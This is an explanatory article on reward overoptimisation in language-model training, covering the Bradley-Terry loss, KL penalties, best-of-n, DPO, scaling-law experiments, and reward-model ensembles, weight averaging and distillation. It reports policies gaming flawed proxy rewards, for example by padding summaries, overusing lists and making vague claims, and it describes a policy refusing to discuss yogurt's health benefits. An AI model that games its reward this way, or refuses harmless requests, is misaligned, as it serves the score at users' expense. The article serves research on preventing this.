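# Reward-model distillation and hidden-state regularisation for robust reward modelling

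## What is reward overoptimisation, and how is it measured?

Reward overoptimisation occurs when developers train a language model so heavily against a learned measure of quality that its score keeps rising while the quality people care about stalls or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer during training, so developers train a second network, a reward model, to predict human judgements, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. The answers improve at first, but the reward model's predictions contain errors, and further optimisation pushes the answers towards whatever it overrates.

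The policy is the language model being trained, and the reference policy is the model that training starts from. The reward model that supplies the scores is called the proxy because it stands in for human judgement. Some researchers try to prevent overoptimisation by combining several reward models into an ensemble. Others use reward-model distillation, which trains the policy so that its probabilities reproduce a reward model's scores, or hidden-state regularisation, which constrains the internal vectors from which the reward model computes a score. All three methods start from the same training pipeline.

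### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on comparisons between answers. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI models described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

To turn pairs into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as a function of the difference between their scores:

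P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human's actual choice (all logarithms here are natural):

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. Widening the correct gap to 3 would reduce the loss to 0.05, so training keeps pushing the scores apart, but more weakly as the gap grows.

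The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. A language model converts the text so far into a hidden state h, a long vector of numbers, and a language-model head converts h into a probability for each possible next token. A reward model instead has a reward head, which is a single vector u. For the reward models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers initialised this head randomly and took the layers beneath it from an already trained language model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025),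 in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the reward as a dot product, r = u · h. The score therefore depends on the text only through h, so two answers with the same hidden state get the same score, even if they read very differently.

### Optimising against the score

The most familiar way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the proxy scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It alternates between sampling a batch from the current policy and taking several gradient steps on that batch. The objective for a prompt x and answers y is

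maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy and β a number that the developer picks. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers that the trained policy writes. This direction is the reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's answers instead, with the ratio turned upside down.

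In practice, developers subtract β · log(π/π_ref) from the reward of each answer. With β = 0.1, an answer that is twenty times as likely under the policy as under the reference loses 0.3 points of reward. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to the text the reward model was trained on. The pipeline hasn't changed much since, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents preferences, a reward model and a KL-constrained policy as the standard form.

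Best-of-n sampling needs no further training of the policy. The reference policy draws n answers, the proxy scores them, and the user sees only the top one. This too amounts to a new policy at some distance from the reference, and there is a formula for the distance. Rank every answer that the reference policy could give by its proxy score, and let u be the share of probability at or below a given answer. For an ordinary sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u is the largest of n uniform numbers, which has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1) × average(log u), and the average of log u works out at −1/n. Hence

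KL(best-of-n ‖ reference) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 405, log n is 6.004 and (n − 1)/n is 0.998, so the divergence is about 5 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It grows slowly with n, reaching 5.9 nats at 1,000 samples and 10 at 60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers commonly treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Its true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error stays small when every answer is improbable. If no answer has a probability above one in a hundred million, then by their bound the error at n = 405 is below 0.004 nats. The formula is therefore suitable for paragraphs of free text, but not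 for a policy that mostly replies "yes" or "no".

### DPO and the implicit reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to get rid of the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rests on the fact that the KL-penalised objective above has an exact solution. Define

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Some rearranging turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The policy can't affect the first term, and the second is at its best, zero, exactly when π equals π_opt. So π_opt is the optimum. Taking logarithms of the definition and solving for the reward gives

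r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss uses only their difference, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the policy and the reference:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

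with y_w the preferred and y_l the rejected answer. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward. Every language model has one relative to a given reference, whether or not anybody trained it for the purpose.

If β = 0.1 and a policy has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the gap in implicit reward is only 0.14, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. A gap of 1 would require the odds between the two answers to shift by a factor of about 22,000.

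Implicit and explicit reward models can generalise differently even when they share the same starting model, data and loss. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit models ranked paraphrased or translated answers less accurately than the explicit models did, but they did as well or better when the prompts moved to mathematics and code. The researchers suggest that this is because raising an implicit reward means raising the probability of particular tokens, which may not raise the reward of a paraphrase and may even lower it. An explicit reward is computed from the hidden state, which can be similar for paraphrases. The experiments count against another explanation, that implicit reward models struggle because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. On a graph problem where finding a solution is much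 harder than checking one, the implicit models reached 99.3% test accuracy without generating a single correct solution.

### The gold-and-proxy experiment

Overoptimisation was first observed using human judgements, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. OpenAI researchers trained policies against one reward model with different KL penalties, then asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and with the most, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences.

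Drawing such curves in detail takes a huge number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by letting a model play the human. Their gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It compared pairs of answers and always marked the one that it scored higher as preferred, which produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons (10% of them held out for testing). On these labels they trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a policy against a proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and recorded the gold score, which played no part in the optimisation. (How well a gold model represents people is a separate question.)

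They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, with the initial policy's average score set to 0. One curve fits each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the errors reduce that improvement. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.25, chosen for easy arithmetic, the best-of-n curve has slope 1 − 0.5d, so the gold gain peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4.

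| d | KL (nats) | n, roughly | Gold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.00 |
| 2.24 | 5 | 405 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

With these coefficients, drawing 405 answers instead of 150 takes nearly three times as much compute and gives a slightly worse result. Best-of-n would lose the whole gain only at an impractically large number of samples.

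Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve still fitted. They acknowledge that the reinforcement-learning curve is less reliable near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

PPO also uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given d corresponds to different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. Comparing remedies at equal KL is therefore fair only within one optimisation method. The two methods look much more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score, though reinforcement learning peaks at a somewhat higher gold score. In this setup, the KL penalty stopped the policy earlier along the same curve of gold score against KL but didn't raise the curve. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

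DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no explicit proxy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO-type methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is much less well established than the rise and fall itself.

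Using models from the GPT-3 family, Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that larger proxies were less prone to overoptimisation. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, *a* could stay the same for all proxy sizes, with only *b* shrinking as the proxy grew. More preference data also helped, but only above roughly 2,000 comparisons; below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same data was not as good as having four times as much data. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

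They found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one. They repeated the setup with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The best gold gain that best-of-n could reach grew in line with √(log M), a quantity that rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that 500-fold increase. For the smallest proxy this form explained 99.2% of the variance, against 80.3% for √M. Plain log M managed 99.0%, so the evidence for very slow growth is a good deal stronger than the evidence for the square root. (They held comparisons per prompt at 300, so what really grew was the number of prompts, from 2 to 1,000.)

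Their theory gives another reason to stop early. In a simplified model with normally distributed gold scores, the achievable gain is at most a constant times the square root of the KL budget or of roughly log M, whichever is smaller. Once the budget exceeds log M, moving further from the reference cannot raise this limit and leaves more room for the proxy's errors.

### Why a proxy can pass its test and still fail

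Developers usually check a reward model on held-out pairs, comparisons they kept out of training. These pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so the check measures accuracy on typical answers, but optimisation selects atypical ones.

As a hypothetical example, suppose one in a thousand of the reference policy's answers is bad but has a quirk that makes the proxy score it above everything else. A random pair contains such an answer about 0.2% of the time, so the flaw lowers held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to notice. But a batch of 405 samples contains at least one such answer a third of the time, and best-of-405 then selects it. With 3,000 samples, this happens 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning can go further, because it can raise the probability of answers so rare that no realistic sample from the reference policy would include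 them.

Gao and colleagues work through the case in which the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and show that such noise alone wouldn't produce the falling part of the curve. Selecting on the proxy selects for quality and noise in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, the gold score rises by half a point for each point of proxy gain, and it never falls. It did fall in their experiments, so either the noise has a different distribution or there is another cause. They attribute most of the fall to out-of-distribution text, meaning text unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may have learned that longer is better without limit, and the policy will eventually reach lengths where that is false. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues,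 2026) gives the same explanation.

One of the questions in the 2022 experiment asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 100 it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90 and the gold score had dropped to −0.34. (Single questions are noisy. At n = 30,000 the choice was an answer about potholes, and the gold model scored that above the sponge.)

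Some direct evidence also suggests that reward models are less accurate on optimised text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the larger reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from the supervised model, but on only 62.3% of pairs from the optimised policy. The labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so the reward model's agreement may have fallen partly because the optimised summaries were harder to tell apart.

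Accuracy scores also do little to predict which of several decent reward models will train the best policy. In the PPO runs reported in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Policies did significantly worse when they and their reward models started from different base models or were trained on different prompts.

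*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), which studies training for several objectives at once, reports an example of this failure. Policies trained on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences refused to describe the health benefits of yogurt when harmlessness was given most of the weight. The reward model used in training scored such refusals positively, but a second reward model for the same objective, which was not used in training, scored them negatively.

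## What does combining several reward models fix, and what does it miss?

The yogurt refusals stood out because a second reward model for the same objective scored them negatively. An ensemble uses several reward models to score every answer and trains the policy on some combination of their scores. This helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and most research on ensembles studies how much their mistakes differ.

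### Why reward models disagree on unfamiliar text

The easiest way to get an ensemble is to train the same network several times on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the reward head and the order of the training pairs. The resulting models have almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of 3 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, varying only the seed. The models' average accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

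On text unlike the training pairs, the models come apart, because the preference data don't determine the scores there. The reward head is the easiest place to see this. The reward is r = u · h, and for one training pair the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to u is

−(1 − p) · (h_w − h_l)

where p is the predicted probability of the human's choice, and h_w and h_l are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected answers. Every training step therefore adds some multiple of h_w − h_l to u. If no training pair differs along some direction of h, no step ever changes u along that direction, and u keeps the random value that it started with.

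Take a hidden state of just two numbers, and suppose that the answers in each training pair differ only in the first number. One head starts at (0, 0.5) and another at (0, −0.5). After training they are at (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and they give exactly the same score gap for every pair in the data. But when an answer comes along whose second number is 4 higher than usual, one head adds 2 points for it and the other subtracts 2. (This example holds h fixed. Real training also changes the layers that compute h, and the data leave much about those layers undetermined too.)

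Optimisation then favours answers that one particular model overrates. Eisenstein and colleagues used each 3-billion-parameter reward model to select the best of 64 summaries. That model's average score was 0.67 for a random summary and 2.88 for the selected one. Models from different pretraining runs gave the selected summaries an average of only 2.35, so about a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to the model that selected them. Two models from different pretraining runs selected the same summary out of 16 only 40% of the time. When the researchers instead trained policies with PPO, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers agreed less as training went on, especially under a weak KL penalty.

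A wide spread of scores therefore suggests that an answer's score depends more on the seed than on the data. Developers can give such answers less reward without knowing which model is wrong.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores of k reward models into one reward R:

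mean: R = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

worst case: R = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

mean minus a variance penalty: R = mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and the developer chooses the number λ. Suppose five models score two answers, and the first model has a flaw that makes it badly overrate answer B.

| Answer | The five scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
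| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 1.3 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| B | 3.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Four of the five models score A higher, but the first model's error is large enough to give B the higher mean, so a policy trained on the mean will learn to write answers like B. The worst-case rule puts A ahead because it uses only the lowest score for each answer, which excludes the inflated one. The variance penalty also puts A ahead, but only if λ is above about 0.28; at λ = 0.1, B would still win. The worst-case rule has no λ to tune, but a single model that underrates a good answer is enough to give that answer a low score.

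Both cautious rules need scores with a common zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't supply. If the first model scored every answer to this prompt 5 points lower, it would give A −3.8 and B −2.0. Those would be the lowest scores for both answers, so the worst-case rule would now pick B, and so would the variance penalty. Each answer's mean score would drop by one point, so ranking by the mean would give the same order as before. Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero point by adding 0.01 · (r(preferred) + r(rejected))² to the training loss, which pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

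### Gains against a gold model

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a version of Gao and colleagues' gold-and-proxy experiment that used openly available models. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the proxies were Pythia models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for simulating human feedback. It labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and each of the five ensemble members trained on all the pairs. In a second set of experiments, the researchers mislabelled 25% of the pairs because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

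The experiments used best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, all three ways of combining reward models, the mean and two more cautious rules, ended with a gold score about 30% higher than the average single reward model. With noisy labels the advantage was about 75%, though the mean still overoptimised and the two cautious rules did not. Overoptimisation was hard to produce using best-of-n with clean labels, so the 30% gain probably comes from better choices among ordinary answers, and little of it from preventing overoptimisation.

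Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains when the score has an arbitrary zero point. With the noisy 44-million-parameter proxies, the gold model scored the ensembles' picks at n = 12,500 above a single model's pick on about 58% of prompts. That is a real improvement, but much less dramatic than a 75% gain. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty.

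The ensembles worked less well with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which restricted the policy so much that its final gold score was lower. The ensembles' performance stayed stable when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

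The variance among the ensemble members changed as the method's theory predicts. With noisy labels, a policy trained on their mean reward drifted towards answers on which the members disagreed, and the variance grew about 2.5-fold. With the penalty at λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20%. Adding a fourth member made a noticeable difference to the final score, but adding a fifth usually made very little.

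There was also no good way to pick a sound reward model in advance and skip the ensemble. Among the individual 44-million-parameter models trained on clean labels, the only one that did not overoptimise had the worst loss on held-out data.

These experiments favour ensembles in one important respect, because the same gold model supplies the labels and evaluates the results. If it scores long answers too highly, for example, the proxies learn that bias and the evaluation rewards it. The experiments can therefore reveal errors that come from random mislabelling, limited data or limited proxies, but not a bias in the labels themselves.

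### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons instead, and varied the seed from pretraining onward. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), then fine-tuned each of the fifteen pretrained models five times as a reward model. This let them compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble share the same pretrained model and differ only in the seed used for fine-tuning on preferences. Members of a pretraining ensemble differ from the start of pretraining, including in the sample of pretraining text they were trained on.

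The table gives best-of-n win rates against a supervised policy, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for dialogue. Both ensembles average their members' rewards. The judge is a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data.

| Task and size of each reward model | One model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
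| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The pretraining ensemble does best in every row, and on summaries its improvement over a single model is roughly twice that of the fine-tuning ensemble. It is also far more expensive, because hardly anyone has five separately pretrained copies of a good language model. A single larger model can give much of the same improvement. On summaries, five models of 770 million parameters (3.85 billion in all) won 85.0% of the time, and one model of 3 billion won 85.3%. On dialogue, the five small models did slightly better than the large one.

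Under PPO, ensembles delayed the collapse more than they prevented it. For summaries with 220-million-parameter reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the larger model's score for the policy from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single reward model, from −0.46 to −1.31 with a fine-tuning ensemble, and from −0.34 to −0.82 with a pretraining ensemble. At 770 million parameters, the score still rose under the weaker penalty only with the pretraining ensemble, from 1.85 to 2.04.

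The larger T5 model's scores may have been too generous, since it was trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to evaluate. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google language model not trained on those preferences, to pick the better of two answers. PaLM 2's choices ranked the methods in much the same order but showed more overoptimisation in the PPO runs.

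The cautious rules mattered less here than in the work of Coste and colleagues. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the worst-case rule was generally a little worse. With 3-billion-parameter models on summaries, the pretraining ensemble won 88.3% of the time under the worst-case rule and 90.0% under the mean. The cautious rules helped slightly only with the smallest models on summaries. This fits the results of Coste and colleagues, who used mostly tiny proxies and found that the cautious rules helped most when the labels were noisy. A penalty on disagreement is useful when the ensemble members are erratic, but helps less as they become more reliable.

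### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement between the models can expose an error only if some of them don't make it. Suppose a third answer, C, is a neat bulleted list that doesn't address the question, and all five models score it 2.5. The mean and the worst case are both 2.5, and the variance, which is the ensemble's measure of uncertainty, is zero. C beats both A and B under every rule.

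Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors by inspecting policies after PPO. On the dialogue task, roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data contained a list. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Training against three of the five members individually also made lists more common. On the summary task, where people had slightly favoured longer summaries, training against the ensemble doubled both the length of the policy's summaries and the length of the longest passage it copied from the source text. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, training against the ensemble or any single member pushed the policy towards short summaries with few numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes few claims that the article could contradict. Neither kind of ensemble helped much on that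 task.

In the example of the two heads, if the preferred answers in the training pairs do tend to have a higher second number, every head learns a positive weight on it, whatever its seed. The heads then all extrapolate in the same direction, and they agree most strongly where they have exaggerated a small preference in the data to an absurd degree. The lists are harder to explain, because the labels showed no obvious preference for them. The members had different pretraining seeds, but they shared an architecture, a pretraining corpus and a set of preference data.

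Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put numbers on the cost of shared errors. Suppose that each of k models scores an answer as its true quality plus an error, that the errors have variance σ², and that the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. Then the error of the mean has variance

σ² · [1/k + ρ · (k − 1)/k]

With ρ = 0, averaging ten models reduces the variance to a tenth of a single model's. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, averaging four models reduces it to 0.625 and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.505. Adding more models never brings it below 0.5, the variance that two independent models would give.

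Developers care about the error in the score of the answer that best-of-n selects. Afrin and Shihab prove that if large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution, best-of-n overstates the quality of its pick by at most √(2v · log n) on average, where v is the variance of the ensemble's error. (This excludes any constant shared by all answers to the prompt.) For n = 405 and σ² = 1, the limit is 3.5 with one model, 2.7 with four models at ρ = 0.5, and 2.5 with infinitely many.

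Analysis of the scores alone also cannot reveal the error that all the models share. If an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every model's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be identical. The five scores of 2.5 for answer C could therefore mean that it is excellent and the models rate it correctly, or that it is useless and all five overrate it. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a human judgement or an exact check of a mathematical result.

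Afrin and Shihab also tried to measure how independent real reward models are. In a panel of four, drawn from a pool of five models from three families, the errors averaged out as if there were about 1.5 independent models. That figure may be too low, because they measured the errors against another learned model, and their own mathematics shows that any mistake in that reference looks the same as an error shared by the whole panel.

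In a separate test on grade-school maths problems, using five reward models instead of one to pick from 32 attempts raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No other method tested for combining the scores, including taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement, clearly beat the plain mean. The test was small, with 120 problems and a generator that solved only 3% of them, so it could have missed modest differences.

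Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families evaluated each solution to a maths problem, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to the word "Yes". The averaged reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. This is a hard case for an ensemble, because the evaluators were prompted language models with no training on preferences, and one of them was the model being trained.

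### Making several models as cheap as one

A full ensemble of k reward models takes k times the memory and computation of a single model to score each answer. PPO also has to run the policy and the reference policy, so adding a full ensemble can be impractical. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) could not run PPO with three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models because they would have had to load all three at once. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, they tried two ways for the members to share most of their weights.

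One option is a shared backbone with separate heads. A single network computes the hidden state h, and k different vectors u₁, …, u_k turn it into k scores. Each head in a model of this size has about 4,000 parameters, so three heads add about 12,000 parameters to the backbone's 7 billion, whereas three full models would need 21 billion. The heads train together with the backbone and differ because they start from different random values, as in the example of the two heads.

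The drawback is that every head takes the same hidden state h as input. If the backbone maps a good answer and a bad one to the same h, every head gives them the same score, and disagreement between the heads can't reveal the mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found that even sharing a pretraining run makes ensemble members too similar, so sharing a backbone would probably be worse.

The evidence on this is mixed. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, compared three heads on a shared 1.3-billion-parameter backbone with three separate models of that size, and took the lowest score in both cases. A 6.7-billion-parameter gold model rated the resulting policies about equally, and both avoided the decline that a single reward model produced. But the separate models shared their pretraining too, so the heads were up against the weaker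 kind of ensemble. (The researchers settled on three members because they understood Coste and colleagues to have found no benefit from a fourth. Coste and colleagues in fact report a noticeable gap between three and four.)

Zhang and colleagues' other design gives each member a LoRA adapter as well as a head. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a network's weights and adds to them the product of two thin matrices, which take little compute to train and little memory to store. Each member thus computes a slightly different hidden state. The adapters alone were not enough, because the underlying language model had never been trained to predict rewards. So the researchers first trained the whole backbone with several heads on one preference dataset, then trained the adapters and heads on another.

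With three members and best-of-n, the LoRA ensemble did as well as three full models, and both did better than separate heads alone. With PPO, the LoRA ensemble had the highest win rates of the designs that were feasible to run. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, its policy scored 4.35 and the policy from the shared backbone scored 4.20, each with an uncertainty of about 0.1, so these scores are weak evidence that the LoRA ensemble is better. LoRA saves memory more than time because the adapters change the hidden states, so each member still has to process the answer separately.

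Weight averaging removes the extra computation needed to score with several reward models. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained network, with different data orders, learning rates and starting checkpoints, and then averages their weights into one model. This works because models that share their pretraining stay close together during fine-tuning, and over short distances the score is nearly linear in the weights, even though the network as a whole is not. The averaged model's score is therefore close to the average of the individual models' scores. Among reward models for Reddit summaries, averaging the weights and averaging the scores gave almost the same accuracy.

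Ramé and colleagues argue that, where the two methods differ, averaging the models' weights is better than averaging their scores. In a simplified two-layer model where each run has probability p of learning to use a given feature of the text, averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature a weight of p. Averaging the weights gives it p · p, because this shrinks both the part of the network that extracts the feature and the part that reads it. A feature that 90% of runs learn then keeps a weight of 0.81, but one that 20% learn drops to 0.04. Quirks of single runs, such as memorised labelling mistakes, should therefore fade. Consistent with this, when the researchers swapped a quarter of the training labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the false labels than the ensemble did and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

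Policies trained against the averaged model also trained for longer before their quality fell, as measured by a larger reward model. One of them beat a policy trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, judged by the same language model that had labelled the training data. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the decline further but didn't raise peak quality. The comparison with ordinary ensembles is limited because, to save compute, the ensemble had only two members. Averaging two models did beat it, but these experiments don't show how six averaged models compare with an ensemble of six.

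Because the method produces only one score, it also loses the ability to penalise disagreement between members. The members must share their pretraining, which rules out the variety that Eisenstein and colleagues found most valuable. The p · p argument applies to shared errors as well, so an error that every run learns has p = 1 and remains in full.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM* ("upcycle-and-merge mixture-of-experts reward model"), get variety from several experts within one network. They copy each of a language model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, into eight parallel experts. One shared expert processes every token and supplies 75% of the layer's output. A small router selects two, four or six of the other seven for each token, and these supply the rest. After training on preferences, Fu and Xue merge the experts in each layer into one by a weighted average.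 The shared expert keeps its 75% weight, and a short calibration run on 1,000 preference pairs sets the weights of the others. The merged reward model is the same size as the original model.

In the paper's tests on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, training took about two hours, compared with one hour for an ordinary reward model and four for an ensemble of four. Scoring was as fast as with the ordinary model, while the ensemble was four times slower. After PPO, the policy from the six-expert version beat the policy from the ensemble's mean in 22.0% of comparisons, lost in 17.6%, and tied in the rest. The policy from the four-expert version lost to the same ensemble policy in 17.1% of comparisons and won in 11.8%.

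Merging doesn't eliminate overoptimisation. The gold score still fell after its peak, though it stayed well above that of the ordinary reward model. With six experts, Fu and Xue's unmerged version mostly kept improving while the merged one declined. The share given to the common expert also matters, and at 10% the policy clearly overoptimised.

The baselines were also weak. An ordinary reward model based on Pythia-1.4B chose the preferred answer in only 44.6% of the helpfulness test pairs, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Beating such a model is weak evidence that the same approach would improve reward models that already work well.

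| Method with k members | Cost of scoring an answer | What the members share | Can disagreement lower the reward? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate models | k full models in memory, k passes | training data, usually pretraining | yes |
| Shared backbone, k heads | one model, one pass | the hidden state | yes, but only disagreement between heads |
| LoRA adapters | one model plus adapters, k passes | most of the weights | yes |
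| WARM | one model, one pass | pretraining | no |
| UMM-RM | one model, one pass | the starting checkpoint and the common expert | no |

### Training one reward model on an ensemble's scores

The ensemble members' scores can also be used to train a single new reward model. The developer gathers a large set of answers, has every member score them, and trains the new model to predict the average score by minimising the squared error. This needs no further human labels, so the answers can include those the policy wrote late in its training, where a reward model trained only on the original pairs is least reliable. Because the new model learns only from the scores, the members can have different pretraining and even different architectures, which weight averaging doesn't allow.

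Like weight averaging, though, it discards the disagreement. If s is the new model's score for an answer, then

average of (s − r_i)² = (s − mean)² + variance

The variance doesn't depend on s, so training doesn't change it, and the new model ends up near the mean whether or not the members agreed. Answer B from the earlier table would enter the training data with a target of 1.3. A developer who wants the new model to be cautious about answers the members disagree on has to lower the target, for example to the penalised score of 0.94 or the worst case of 0.80. The new model will also copy any errors the members share.

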